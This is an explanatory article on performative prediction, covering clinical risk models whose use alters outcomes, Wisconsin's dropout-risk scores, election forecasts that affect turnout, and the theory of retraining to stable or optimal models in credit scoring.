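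With the numbers from the cancer example, suppose 100 patients have a 30% risk of shock and another 100 have a 60% risk, and nobody used to get early treatment. The alert now goes off for the second group, and treatment halves their risk to 30%. Shock cases fall from 90 to 60, but the model's AUC also falls, from 0.65 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. Its Brier score worsens from 0.225 to 0.255 because the 60% forecast is now twice the actual rate.

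In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* (2019), Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned that a model will appear to degrade faster when it and the treatment that follows it work better. A hospital that didn't understand this might switch off an alert that was preventing 30 cases of shock.

The direction of the calibration error is a clue to whether using a model helped or harmed patients. There were more deaths than forecast among the cancer patients, and fewer cases of shock than forecast among the sepsis patients. But fewer cases than forecast could also mean that the alert overestimated the risk from the start. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* suggests also recording how often clinicians act on the alert, because if they nearly always do, poor apparent accuracy could be a sign that the alert is working.

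Hundreds of American hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that, in a study at a large academic centre, the model had an AUC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and gave alerts during 18% of all hospital stays. These results suggest that the model was poor, but it can be hard to tell, because treatment prompted by alerts may prevent some of the cases the model correctly predicted. Suppose that 100 patients are heading for sepsis, the model gives an alert for 60 of them, and treatment prevents sepsis in 40 of those 60. Of the 60 patients who still develop sepsis, 40 had no alert, so the model appears to have missed two-thirds of cases even though it caught 60% of them.

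The published figures don't show that this happened, and there is at least one other possible explanation. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* points out that developers had trained such models on an older definition of sepsis, which international guidelines replaced in 2016. A model can perform poorly in use because its forecasts are bad, the definition has changed or care is good, and accuracy figures alone can't show which.

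### Retraining on the patients it changed

The usual response to a model that has lost its calibration is to retrain it on recent patients. At the cancer hospital, the retrained model would predict that 80% of patients with fast-growing tumours die. It would be calibrated, with an AUC of 0.75 and a Brier score of 0.185, both better than the scores in the table. The hospital would still withhold radiotherapy from these patients, and 80% of them would die. The 80% forecast is therefore a fixed point and performatively stable. It is also performatively optimal under the Brier score, because any forecast low enough to get these patients treated would be less accurate.

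*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar hypothetical case. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, just too low for them to get ECMO. They die, and after retraining the model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients.

Retraining the sepsis alert would cause a different harm, because the new model would give everyone a 30% risk, the alert would stop, and the second group's risk would return to 60%. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), Liley, Emerson and colleagues compare this to flu vaccination. A high forecast risk leads to widespread vaccination, flu becomes rarer, and a new forecast based on the vaccinated population makes vaccines seem unnecessary. If a hospital keeps retraining, the forecasts may settle down or swing back and forth indefinitely.

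Acting on a score can also distort the estimated effect of a single risk factor. Liley and colleagues imagine a score that correctly shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission. Doctors take patients off the drug, and admissions fall. If the hospital then fits a new score to the original prescriptions and the later admissions, the drug will look safer than it is. Liley and colleagues also proved that a better statistical method can produce less accurate forecasts in such data, so a hospital may keep an old score when an improved one is available.

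A model can have this problem even before it influences anyone's care, because its data already reflect the treatment patients received. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model meant to identify hospital patients with pneumonia who were at low risk and could be sent home. The model predicted a low risk of death for people with asthma. The asthma patients in the data had probably survived because they received intensive hospital care, which new patients would lose if they were sent home.

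QRISK3, a score that British family doctors use, estimates a person's risk of heart disease or stroke over ten years. National guidelines say doctors should consider statins for anyone above 10%, according to *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*. To apply that rule, a doctor would want to know the patient's risk without statins. But van Geloven and colleagues note that the developers ignored statins that people started during the ten years. If many similar patients started them, somebody with an untreated risk of 12% might get a score of 9% and be told she doesn't need statins.

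Training only on people who went untreated doesn't solve this, because doctors had reasons for not treating them. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) develops a proposal from Liley and colleagues in which the hospital calculates no score for some patients, so the score can't influence their care. The hospital then retrains the model on these patients alone. It must choose them in advance rather than look afterwards for people who happened to go untreated, and they forgo any benefit from the score.

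Hold-out patients would keep the sepsis alert working, but they wouldn't help the cancer patients. A new model trained on hold-out patients would give the fast group the same 60% forecast as before, and the hospital would withhold treatment again. That forecast was accurate for the original patients' risk with radiotherapy, but the hospital used it to decide who should go without it.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a paper about decisions to stop treatment, suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. The second approach comes closer to providing the missing information, although those patients may have been unusually fit or determined.

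### One risk for each treatment

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a different kind of forecast, which gives the patient's risk under each available treatment. Researchers call this *prediction under intervention*. For the cancer patients it would be:

| | Risk of death with radiotherapy | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 30% | 30% |
| Fast-growing tumour | 60% | 80% |

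A doctor who sees these four numbers will treat the fast group and can spare the slow group. The forecasts can also remain correct when the hospital changes its policy, because treating fewer people doesn't alter the risk for those it does treat. The theorem about calibration before and after concerns a single forecast per patient, so it doesn't stop a model of this kind from being both calibrated and useful. (Whether a paid adviser has reason to state every one of these risks honestly is a separate problem.)

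They are difficult to estimate. Adding treatment to the model's inputs and switching it from "yes" to "no" isn't enough. Van Geloven and colleagues tried this with PREDICT, a model built on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, it predicts a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If she is entered as not taking the medication, her predicted risk drops to 11%. The medication is unlikely to cause the higher risk. People who take it often have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk but isn't included in the model.

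A factor that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome is a *confounder*. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024), in *From algorithms to action*, give the example of age in early lung cancer, since older patients are less likely to get surgery and more likely to die. Suppose 80 of 100 younger patients have surgery, and 20 of 100 older ones. The rest get radiotherapy. The risks of death are:

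| | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 20% | 30% |
| Older | 50% | 60% |
| Everyone | 26% | 54% |

Surgery lowers the risk by 10 points in both age groups, but in the bottom row it seems to lower it by 28 because most of the surgical patients were young. A researcher who knows the patients' ages can correct for this by comparing patients of the same age. If surgeons also avoided operating on frail patients and nobody recorded frailty, the estimates would still be wrong, and the researcher couldn't tell from the data.

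Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) make this objection in *Precision psychiatry*. Forecasts from ordinary medical records are valid only if the researchers have measured every confounder, and no test can confirm that they have. Forecasting is even harder when treatment changes over time, because a patient's condition results from the last treatment and affects the next one. The finished model is also hard to check, because researchers see only what happened to each patient under the treatment she got.

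Randomised trials avoid confounding because chance decides who gets which treatment, but most are too small to give reliable forecasts for many different kinds of patient. *From algorithms to action* also mentions methods that use partial information about a confounder missing from the data, and sensitivity analyses that estimate how much such a confounder could matter. Both reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it. An imperfect forecast for the treatment the cancer patients will get may still serve them better than an accurate 60% for one they won't get.

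### Counting patients instead of errors

A hospital can avoid relying on these assumptions by testing how using the model affects patients. In a *cluster-randomised trial*, researchers pick some groups of clinicians at random to use the model and compare their patients with those of the other groups. With enough patients, such a trial of the cancer model would show that 55% died where clinicians used it and 45% where they didn't, regardless of any change in the AUC. Comparing deaths before and after clinicians started using the model is less reliable, because other things may have changed at the same time.

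Cluster trials are expensive and slow. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* notes that a randomised trial typically takes at least a year, by which time the model may be out of date, and that redefining the disease midway could ruin the comparison. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* adds that a trial can be unethical and that its result may not apply to a hospital with different patients.

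*From algorithms to action* describes a cheaper test that needs no new patients because it uses an existing trial of the treatment. Researchers look only at patients whose random assignment matched what the model's policy would have recommended. In a trial of radiotherapy, those matching the hospital's policy would be the slow group with treatment, of whom 30% died, and the fast group without it, of whom 80% died. With groups of equal size, the overall death rate would be 55%, compared with 45% for the opposite policy. The test assumes that doctors would always follow the recommendation, whereas a cluster trial would show whether they do.

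Cluster trials measure the average effect of giving clinicians a model, but they don't show whether its forecasts are right for each treatment. Two patients with the same risks may want different things, and each needs those forecasts to choose a treatment. *From algorithms to action* therefore advises that when a cluster trial is cheap, building an ordinary model and testing it in one may be enough. When trials are costly or unethical, the paper favors models that predict the risk under each treatment.

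Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that, as of 2025, guidance from the American and European medicines agencies called for monitoring AI models after deployment, but mainly for predictive performance. The cancer model could pass that kind of monitoring even though patients do worse, and the sepsis alert could fail it.

### When an ordinary risk score is enough

Seyedsalehi and colleagues think the case against non-causal models has gone too far. They were replying to a paper on psychiatry, which had concluded that any such model "may be futile at best and actively harmful at worse". They concede that doctors can't use a forecast of risk under current care to choose between treatments, but argue that they can use it to identify people who need more help. If a treatment works on average, they think it is sensible to offer it to those at highest risk. They cite OxMIV, a tool that estimates the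 risk that somebody with severe mental illness will commit a violent offence within a year. Clinicians can use it to decide who should get a further assessment, closer follow-up or help with housing.

The results on harmful prophecies partly support them. In that setting, giving a high-risk group an extra treatment harms the group only if the treatment itself is bad for it. An ordinary score is therefore much safer for adding care than for taking it away. The radiotherapy, ECMO and pneumonia examples all involve taking care away.

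But a hospital may not keep to the safer use. In the Science Media Centre's collection of reactions, Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery, imagines a tool that predicts recovery after knee replacement. Doctors mean to use it to decide who would benefit from intensive rehabilitation, but places are limited, so the hospital ends up reserving them for patients with the best forecasts. The others get less physiotherapy and recover slowly, which makes the tool's forecasts appear accurate.

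## Dropout-risk scores in Wisconsin schools

Unlike the hypothetical cancer model, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System was used in practice, and researchers have tried to measure whether its forecasts affected graduation. From 2012 to 2023, it gave schools a yearly estimate of each student's chance of finishing high school on time. Schools used the estimates to decide whom to help, which is safer than using them to take help away, and the main risk was that the forecasts would make no difference.

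*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, by Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), cites a federal survey in which 52% of American public schools said they had such a system by 2015.

### What schools saw

According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's help page for school staff, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the score ran from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning higher risk. A score of 60 meant that 60% of very similar students in earlier years had graduated within four years of starting high school.

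The models used more than 40 facts about the student and the school, including attendance, suspensions, test results, race and family income. Every year, the department trained new models on the five most recent cohorts whose outcomes it knew. For eighth-graders in 2020–21, it used students who had been in eighth grade from 2011–12 through 2015–16.

Each score had a margin of error, which was about 3 points for nearly everyone. The risk category depended on where the resulting range lay relative to 78.5:

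| Category | Rule | Usual scores | Share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Whole range below 78.5 | Below 75.5 | 11% | Under 70% |
| Moderate risk | Range includes 78.5 | 75.5 to 81.5 | 6% | 83% |
| Low risk | Whole range above 78.5 | Above 81.5 | 83% | 97% |

Staff could see the score, the category and separate risk ratings for attendance, behaviour, changes of school and test results. School counsellors mostly used them to sort new ninth-graders. The department advised schools to look at high-risk students first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department gave no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores. No one systematically recorded what help students received. Between 2018 and 2021, staff in about two-thirds of districts logged on at least once a year.

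### Good ranking, poor calibration

Perdomo and colleagues checked the scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders. The AUC was 0.80, so the scores ranked students fairly well. But they were badly calibrated, because students graduated much more often than their scores implied.

The researchers call this error benign, since schools use the scores to rank students and higher scores still went with higher graduation rates. But the ranking is fair only if the error is the same for everyone, and it differed by race. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, white students had scores of about 35 and non-white students about 60. A school that started with the lowest scores would reach the white students first, although both groups were equally likely to drop out. Non-white students would be reached later because their scores were better calibrated, even though one of the system's aims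 was to narrow racial gaps in graduation.

Counselling and tutoring are unlikely to have raised anyone's chance of graduating from 35% to 80%, although successful help can also make a forecast look too pessimistic, as treatment did with the septic-shock alert. The researchers' own model, trained on data from the same cohorts, was well calibrated both overall and for non-white students, so the error was probably avoidable.

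### Students on either side of the line

High-risk students graduate less often than others, but that doesn't show whether the label helped them. To find out, Perdomo and colleagues used a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares people just either side of a cut-off. Suppose one student's score plus margin comes to 78.4 and another's comes to 78.6. They are almost equally likely to graduate, but only the first gets the high-risk label. If the label brings help and the help works, students just below the line should graduate more often than students just above it. (Sudden changes like this break the smoothness assumptions in much of the theory of performative forecasts, though Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, manages without them.)

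The researchers took students within one point of the line, in districts that logged on at least once a year. They fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side and measured the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. They also checked that students on the two sides had similar attendance and backgrounds, and that scores didn't bunch up on one side, which could have meant that somebody was adjusting them. They then repeated the analysis with narrower and wider windows:

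| Change of label | Window | Students | Change in graduation rate (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high | 1 point | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Moderate to high | 0.5 points | 952 | +5.7 | −4.0 to 15.5 |
| Moderate to high | 2 points | 3,461 | +2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 |
| Low to moderate | 1 point | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |

A gain of 4.8 points would be impressive, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But every interval includes zero, so the label may have had no effect. Perdomo and colleagues say their conclusions don't depend on the window. That is true of the uncertainty, but the estimate halves when the window doubles. A study like this would need about four times as many students near the line to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of 4.8 points.

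The design also measures only the effect of the label, not the value of the whole system. If a counsellor read the scores and ignored the labels, she would treat students at 78.4 and 78.6 alike, and the comparison would find no effect even if she was helping both. If she had time for only one of them, the label might move her help from one to the other, and the gap between them would include the loss to the student who went without. The result applies only to students near the line, not to somebody with a score of 30.

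Other evidence is no more encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues describe a randomised trial of early warning systems in 73 Midwestern schools that found a small drop in chronic absence after a year but no effect on the other outcomes measured, such as suspensions. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. In a letter to district administrators, it said it wanted to explore tools that would meet the current needs of staff and students. Perdomo and colleagues published their study at a conference in 2025 with its conclusions unchanged.

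### Choosing schools instead of students

Even if the help worked, schools may not have needed individual scores to direct it. Perdomo and colleagues trained two new models on about 160,000 students and tested them on another 40,000. One model used all the available information. The other used only facts about the student's school and district, such as average test scores, local incomes and spending per pupil, so it gave classmates in the same year the same score.

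Adding information about individual students raised the model's AUC by about 0.08. Of the 11% of students with the lowest forecasts from the full model, 61% graduated, compared with 68% of those ranked lowest by a model that used only school and district information. The full model was therefore better at finding future dropouts, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that this makes no difference to how many dropouts the help would prevent.

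Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so 11% is 7,150. If help raises every student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, helping either group produces about 360 more graduates. The full model's group contains some 500 more future dropouts, but this doesn't change the result unless many students in either group were already almost certain to graduate and so couldn't gain five points.

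The results depend heavily on the assumption that everyone gains the same five points. If help instead prevented one in eight dropouts, using the full model would lead to about 350 more graduates and using the school-level model to about 290. The comparison at the cut-off can't show which assumption is right, because the students near it all had similar scores. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that the school-level model might even lead to more graduates than the full model. Students in the school-level group had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been closer to graduating and easier to help.

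School-level targeting needs less data and allows remedies that individual scores can't direct, such as smaller classes. In an interview with the news site The Markup (2023), Perdomo called it "much more actionable". Its main drawback is that it overlooks struggling students in good schools. About 10% of students in the test had less than a 90% chance of graduating under the full model but fell outside the school-level model's high-risk group. The researchers reply that counsellors at those schools have fewer at-risk students and more time for each.

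### Where school-level targeting works

School-level information predicts dropout so well in Wisconsin because its school districts are heavily segregated by income and race, so students at the same school tend to have similar chances of graduating. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues think the finding might hold in similar states, such as Minnesota, but caution against applying it to places like New York City.

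Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) use a mathematical model to reach a more general version of this result in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*. In their model, forecasts for individuals beat averages for schools, hospitals or neighbourhoods only when inequality between those units is low and the budget is high.

But segregation alone doesn't make individual forecasts unnecessary. In *Who Pays the RENT?*, Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025) used court records from St. Louis, one of the most segregated cities in the United States, to study outreach workers who go door to door telling tenants how to avoid eviction. Sending workers only to high-risk homes reached many more households at risk than sending them to every home in the worst neighbourhoods.

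Mashiat and colleagues give two reasons for the different result. Eviction risk was much more spread out across St. Louis than the city's segregation would suggest. Outreach to a whole neighbourhood also takes time away from people at risk, because the worker visits every door, including those of people in no danger. Shirali and colleagues assume in their model that whoever hands out the help already knows who is best off and skips them. This is reasonable for a school, where teachers know their students and can direct extra resources to the ones who need them. School-level targeting may therefore work partly because the school then chooses which students to help.

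### Better forecasts or more help

A dropout forecast can raise the graduation rate only by changing what somebody does for a student:

extra graduates = students who get help because of the forecast × average rise in their chance of graduating

The first factor is zero if counsellors don't look at the score, have no time to act on it or would have helped the same students anyway, and the second is zero if the help doesn't work. Better calibration or discrimination can't make up for a zero in either factor. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that finding students who needed help was fairly easy in Wisconsin, and that the main difficulty was finding help that reliably works.

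An agency with money to spend can improve its forecasts or help more people. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two using the *prediction-access ratio*, the gain from a small increase in capacity divided by the gain from an equally small improvement in prediction. In a simple model, the benefit of help varies between people along a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The agency can help a share α of the population, and its forecasts explain a fraction γ² of the variation in benefit. If it helps those with the highest forecasts, the total benefit per head of population is

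V = αμ + γσφ(z)

Here z is the cut-off for getting help, in standard deviations above the average forecast, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. The term αμ is what the agency would achieve by picking people at random, and the rest is what the forecasts add. The slope of V is μ + γσz as α rises and σφ(z) as γ rises. When α is small, φ(z) is roughly αz, so if μ is small compared with σ, the ratio is about

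γ/α

The scarcer the help, the more an extra place is worth compared with a better forecast. A better forecast only improves the choice of which few people get help, whereas an extra place helps someone who would have gone without. The result assumes that help benefits most people, so it doesn't apply to, say, an invasive medical test. It also assumes that the agency can predict how much each person would benefit, which is harder than predicting who is at risk.

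*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) applied the idea to German jobseekers. Out of 1,000 jobseekers, about 150 stay unemployed for more than a year, and an employment office would like to find them early. The paper's model explained 15% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, which is typical of forecasts about people's lives. If the office has time to see the 100 people predicted to be unemployed longest, it finds 42 of the 150. If it can see 250, it finds 84.

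A perfect forecast would do even better, since all of the first 100 people would be long-term unemployed, but nobody knows how to make one. The choice among realistic models mattered much less. A decision tree simple enough to fit on a sheet of paper found only 1% to 8% fewer of the long-term unemployed than the full model. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found that, in theory, better prediction helps most when forecasts explain almost none or nearly all of the variation. In between, if the office can see no more people than are in need, it finds more people in need by adding a percentage point of capacity than by explaining another percentage point of the variation.

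The two improvements may cost very different amounts, so the office should expand capacity only if the cost of doing so, divided by the cost of better prediction, is less than the prediction-access ratio. These figures measure how many people the office finds, not how many get jobs, and the 84 are no better off unless the office can offer them help that works.

Later work shows that the answer also depends on how an agency measures success. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) simulated a cash-payment programme in Ethiopia that could spend its money on $100 payments or on $13 surveys to identify poor households. When they measured success by the number of poor households paid, it was best to expand payments and surveys together. When they gave more weight to the very poorest, it was better to spend much of the initial budget on surveys.

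## Election forecasts and credit scores: forecasts that stay true after publication

Wisconsin's dropout scores went to a few staff in each school, and researchers couldn't establish that the scores changed anything. An election forecast can reach millions of voters, who decide the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that in 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this kind of influence makes accurate economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast published with enough authority would prompt economic activity that made the forecast wrong. He believed this problem affected all forecasts about society but not forecasts of natural events.

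Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him in a 1954 paper on prices, and Herbert Simon answered him the same year in a paper on elections. They concluded that a published forecast can in principle come true even though people react to it, as long as a small change in the forecast never causes a jump in the outcome.

### Crossing the diagonal

Suppose a forecaster privately gives a candidate an 80% chance of winning. If she publishes that number, some of the candidate's supporters will think the race is over and stay at home, and the higher the number, the more of them will do so. Let the candidate's actual chance, once the forecaster has published p, be

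f(p) = 0.9 − 0.2p

Publishing 80% lowers the actual chance to 74%. If she publishes 74% instead, the chance is 75.2%. Only 75% comes true.

A square graph shows why such a number must exist. The published forecast runs along the bottom, the actual chance runs up the side, and a diagonal joins the bottom left corner to the top right. A forecast comes true if the curve for f meets the diagonal there. This candidate's line starts at 90% on the left edge, above the diagonal, and ends at 70% on the right edge, below it, so it has to cross the diagonal somewhere. Any unbroken curve that runs from the left edge to the right and stays inside the square must also meet the diagonal, because the diagonal starts at the bottom of the left edge and ends at the top of the right edge, so the curve can't start below it or end above it.

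Lifting the pen from the paper corresponds to a jump in f. A single policymaker who acts whenever a forecast passes 50% can cause a jump. An electorate is less likely to cause one because voters differ in how confident they must be of the result before they stay home, so a slightly higher forecast changes only a few voters' decisions.

The curve can also cross the diagonal more than once. Simon considered bandwagon effects, in which voters move towards the candidate who is ahead. Suppose a candidate's chance of winning is 20% after any forecast up to 40%, 80% after any forecast of at least 60%, and rises in a straight line in between. A forecast of 20%, 50% or 80% would then come true. A forecaster who cared only about being right could publish any of the three, and her choice would largely decide the election. The 1954 argument answers Morgenstern's objection, but it doesn't show that the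 forecast is harmless. It also gives no method for finding the right number when the forecaster doesn't know f.

### Do win probabilities keep voters at home?

Markets react to forecasts. On the night of the 2018 US midterm elections, the website FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts, and its live forecast briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, report that the odds of a Republican win on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50%, and that yields on US government bonds briefly rose by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. The forecast was a mistake, so the markets and the website probably weren't both responding to the same good news for Republicans.

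Westwood and colleagues wanted to know whether forecasts also affect voters. News reports once gave mainly each candidate's share of support in the polls, but many now give a probability of winning, which is usually much further from 50%. In a survey experiment, 4,151 Americans read about an imaginary Senate race. Some saw the expected vote share of a candidate they agreed with, some saw the equivalent chance of winning, and some saw both. These were the average answers when the candidate was well ahead:

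| What people saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they gave |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

The two rows describe the same race, but people who saw the chance of winning expected a landslide and were more certain who would win. Across the whole experiment, 38% of people gave the same number for the vote share and the chance of winning, which suggests that many didn't distinguish between them.

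The survey provided little evidence about turnout, because about 93% of people said they would vote whatever they had read. Westwood and colleagues therefore ran a game in which voting cost money. Each of 1,171 players received $15 and played five rounds on a randomly chosen team. Players gained $2 if their team won, lost $2 if it didn't, and could pay $1 to vote for it. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a vote share and a chance of winning. They believed both numbers came from a poll of the players, but the researchers had picked them at random.

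Compared with even odds, a 70% chance of winning lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points, and a 90% chance lowered it by 6.9. The forecast vote share had no detectable effect. Its estimated effect per percentage point was nearly as large as that of the chance of winning, but it was never more than ten points from 50%, while the chance of winning could be 40 or more points away. The same is true in real elections, so the comparison is fair.

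Players seem to have roughly judged whether the race was still open. They weren't calculating the value of their vote. Winning instead of losing was worth $4, so paying $1 to vote made sense only for someone with more than a 25% chance of casting the deciding vote. In a follow-up, the researchers told players that their group had anywhere from about 32 to 512 members, but this didn't change the effect of the forecast.

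In 2016 most forecasters gave Hillary Clinton between a 70% and a 99% chance of winning. She lost Michigan by 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8. Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts may have lowered turnout enough to matter. But lower turnout changes the result only if it affects one side more than the other. Suppose 51% of an electorate prefers the leading candidate, and 60% of each side would normally vote. If turnout falls by 3.4 points on both sides, the leader still gets 51% of the vote. If it falls by that much only among the leader's supporters, the leader gets 49.5% and loses.

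In the game, voting fell by about as much on teams that were behind as on teams that were ahead, so it doesn't support a one-sided effect. The case for a one-sided effect in 2016 rests on other evidence. The websites that published win probabilities had mostly left-leaning audiences, more Democrats than Republicans expected an easy win, and in the survey experiment the forecast raised people's certainty most when their own candidate was leading. Responding to a FiveThirtyEight podcast discussion of the study, the researchers wrote that they couldn't say definitively whether forecasts had played a decisive role.

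Evidence from real elections is consistent with this but less direct. In surveys from 1952 to 2016, Americans who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote. Turnout in French overseas territories was 12 points lower when they voted after mainland exit polls came out. But an exit poll leaves much less doubt than a forecast, so it should discourage more people from voting.

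Even a small effect on votes can make f steep. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* points out that small shifts in the vote matter more in a close race. In the survey experiment, 55% of the vote meant an 87% chance of winning. A candidate's chance of winning would rise by about nine percentage points if their vote share went from 50% to 51%, but by only about five if it went from 54% to 55%.

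A forecaster could hardly learn f from election results. If she always published 80% and those candidates won 74% of the time, she would need about 400 elections to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, asks when estimating how people respond is worth the effort, and notes that the theory of performative prediction doesn't address this. An election forecaster would probably have to rely on experiments like the voting game. A bank makes thousands of similar loans, so it can learn much more from experience.

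### A stable forecast and an optimal one

Suppose a bank forecasts the chance that a customer will fail to repay a loan, and charges more interest when that chance is higher. The extra interest makes the loan harder to repay, so the forecast helps to bring about the default. For one type of customer, let

f(p) = 0.05 + 0.5p

The forecast that comes true is 10%. At this fixed point, customers are charged for a 10% risk, and 10% of them default. If the forecast were 0%, only 5% would default.

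Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), whose paper founded the study of performative prediction in machine learning, extended the idea from single numbers to whole models. Let R(θ, φ) be the average loss of model θ on the data that appear after the bank has put model φ into use. A model s is *performatively stable* if

R(s, s) ≤ R(θ, s) for every model θ

and a model o is *performatively optimal* if

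R(o, o) ≤ R(θ, θ) for every model θ

The two conditions differ only in the second argument on the right, which sets the data used to judge the rivals.

If the bank gives all these customers the same forecast and measures its loss by the Brier score, the stable forecast of 10% scores 0.09. The optimal forecast is 0%, which scores 0.05 because defaults fall to 5% and become easier to predict. The bank can't discover this from its own records. Among the customers it charged for a 10% risk, one in ten defaulted, so a forecast of 0% would have scored 0.10 on those data, worse than the forecast in use.

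Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide such a change into *learning* (fitting the present data better) and *steering* (moving people to where they are easier to predict). Switching from 10% to 0% worsens the fit to the present data by 0.01, and steering then improves the score by 0.05.

Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking stability takes data from only one model. The bank collects the results, trains a new model on them and sees whether it gets the same model back. To confirm that a model is optimal, the bank would have to know how every alternative would have affected its customers.

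### Retraining until the forecast stops moving

Retraining can lead to a stable forecast without anybody intending it, as in the cancer example. If the bank's next forecast is always the default rate that followed its last one, then

p(t+1) = f(p(t))

The bank first forecasts a default rate of 20%, observes 15%, and adopts that as its new forecast. The next observed rates are 12.5% and 11.25%. The distance from 10% halves each time, so the forecast soon settles near 10%.

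Now take a navigation app that forecasts the chance of a traffic jam on a main road. Drivers avoid the road when a jam looks likely, and they respond strongly:

f(p) = 1.25 − 1.5p, but never below 0 or above 1

A forecast of 50% would come true. But if the app starts at 52%, retraining produces forecasts of 47%, 54.5%, 43%, 60%, 35%, 73%, 16% and 100%. The forecast then alternates between 0% and 100% forever and is completely wrong every time. The error grows by half in each round because the slope of f is −1.5. When the slope stays between −1 and 1 and never gets close to either, errors shrink and retraining converges.

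The main theorem of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues generalises this condition to models with many parameters. It involves three quantities:

- ε measures how strongly people respond. When the model's parameters move by some distance, the data may move by at most ε times that distance. (The distance between two sets of data is the *earth mover's distance*, the least average distance that points must travel to turn one set into the other.)
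- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model. It must be greater than zero, a condition called *strong convexity*.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable model, and each round multiplies the distance from that model by at most εβ/γ. For a single forecast of a yes-or-no outcome, scored by squared error, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the steepest slope of f, so the condition becomes ε < 1. The bank's ε is 0.5, which is why its error halves each round. The app's ε is 1.5, so the convergence guarantee doesn't apply to it.

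Retraining can fail if any of these conditions is missing. Suppose the loss is a straight line, y × θ, where θ can be anything from −1 to 1, and the model shifts y slightly, so that y = εθ for some small positive ε. If θ is positive, y is positive, and retraining sets θ to −1. That makes y negative, so the next retraining sets θ to 1. The model keeps switching between the two extremes however small ε is, because without curvature in the loss, a tiny change in the data can move the best model all the way across its range.

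The same paper limits how far apart stable and optimal models can be. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data, then

distance between any stable model and any optimal one ≤ 2Lε/γ

For the Brier score, L is 1, so the limit is ε. If a ten-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by only half a point, ε is 0.05, and the stable forecast is within five percentage points of the optimal one. For the bank, the limit is 50 points and the actual distance is ten. The guarantee is therefore most useful when people hardly react to the forecast, which is also when the distinction between stable and optimal forecasts matters least.

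### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation that later papers often reused. They used public records of 18,357 borrowers, about 45% of whom had defaulted. A simple model predicted default from ten facts about each person. The simulated borrowers saw the model and changed three of these facts to get a better score: how much of their available credit they used, and how many open credit lines and property loans they had. The changes made them look safer but did not affect whether they repaid. The researchers then retrained the model on the altered records, the borrowers adjusted again, and the cycle repeated.

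The model settled within a few rounds when the response was weak but never settled when it was strong. The theorem's condition proved stricter than necessary. The researchers also tested a method that takes one small step towards a better model in each round, and it converged for weak responses even though none of the settings met the condition that guarantees convergence.

The simulation illustrated the theorem but couldn't show how real borrowers behave, because every simulated borrower followed the same formula. It also left out the effect of interest on repayment. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) used the same simulator to compare stable models with optimal ones. The stable models had significantly higher losses, even where borrowers responded weakly enough for retraining to converge.

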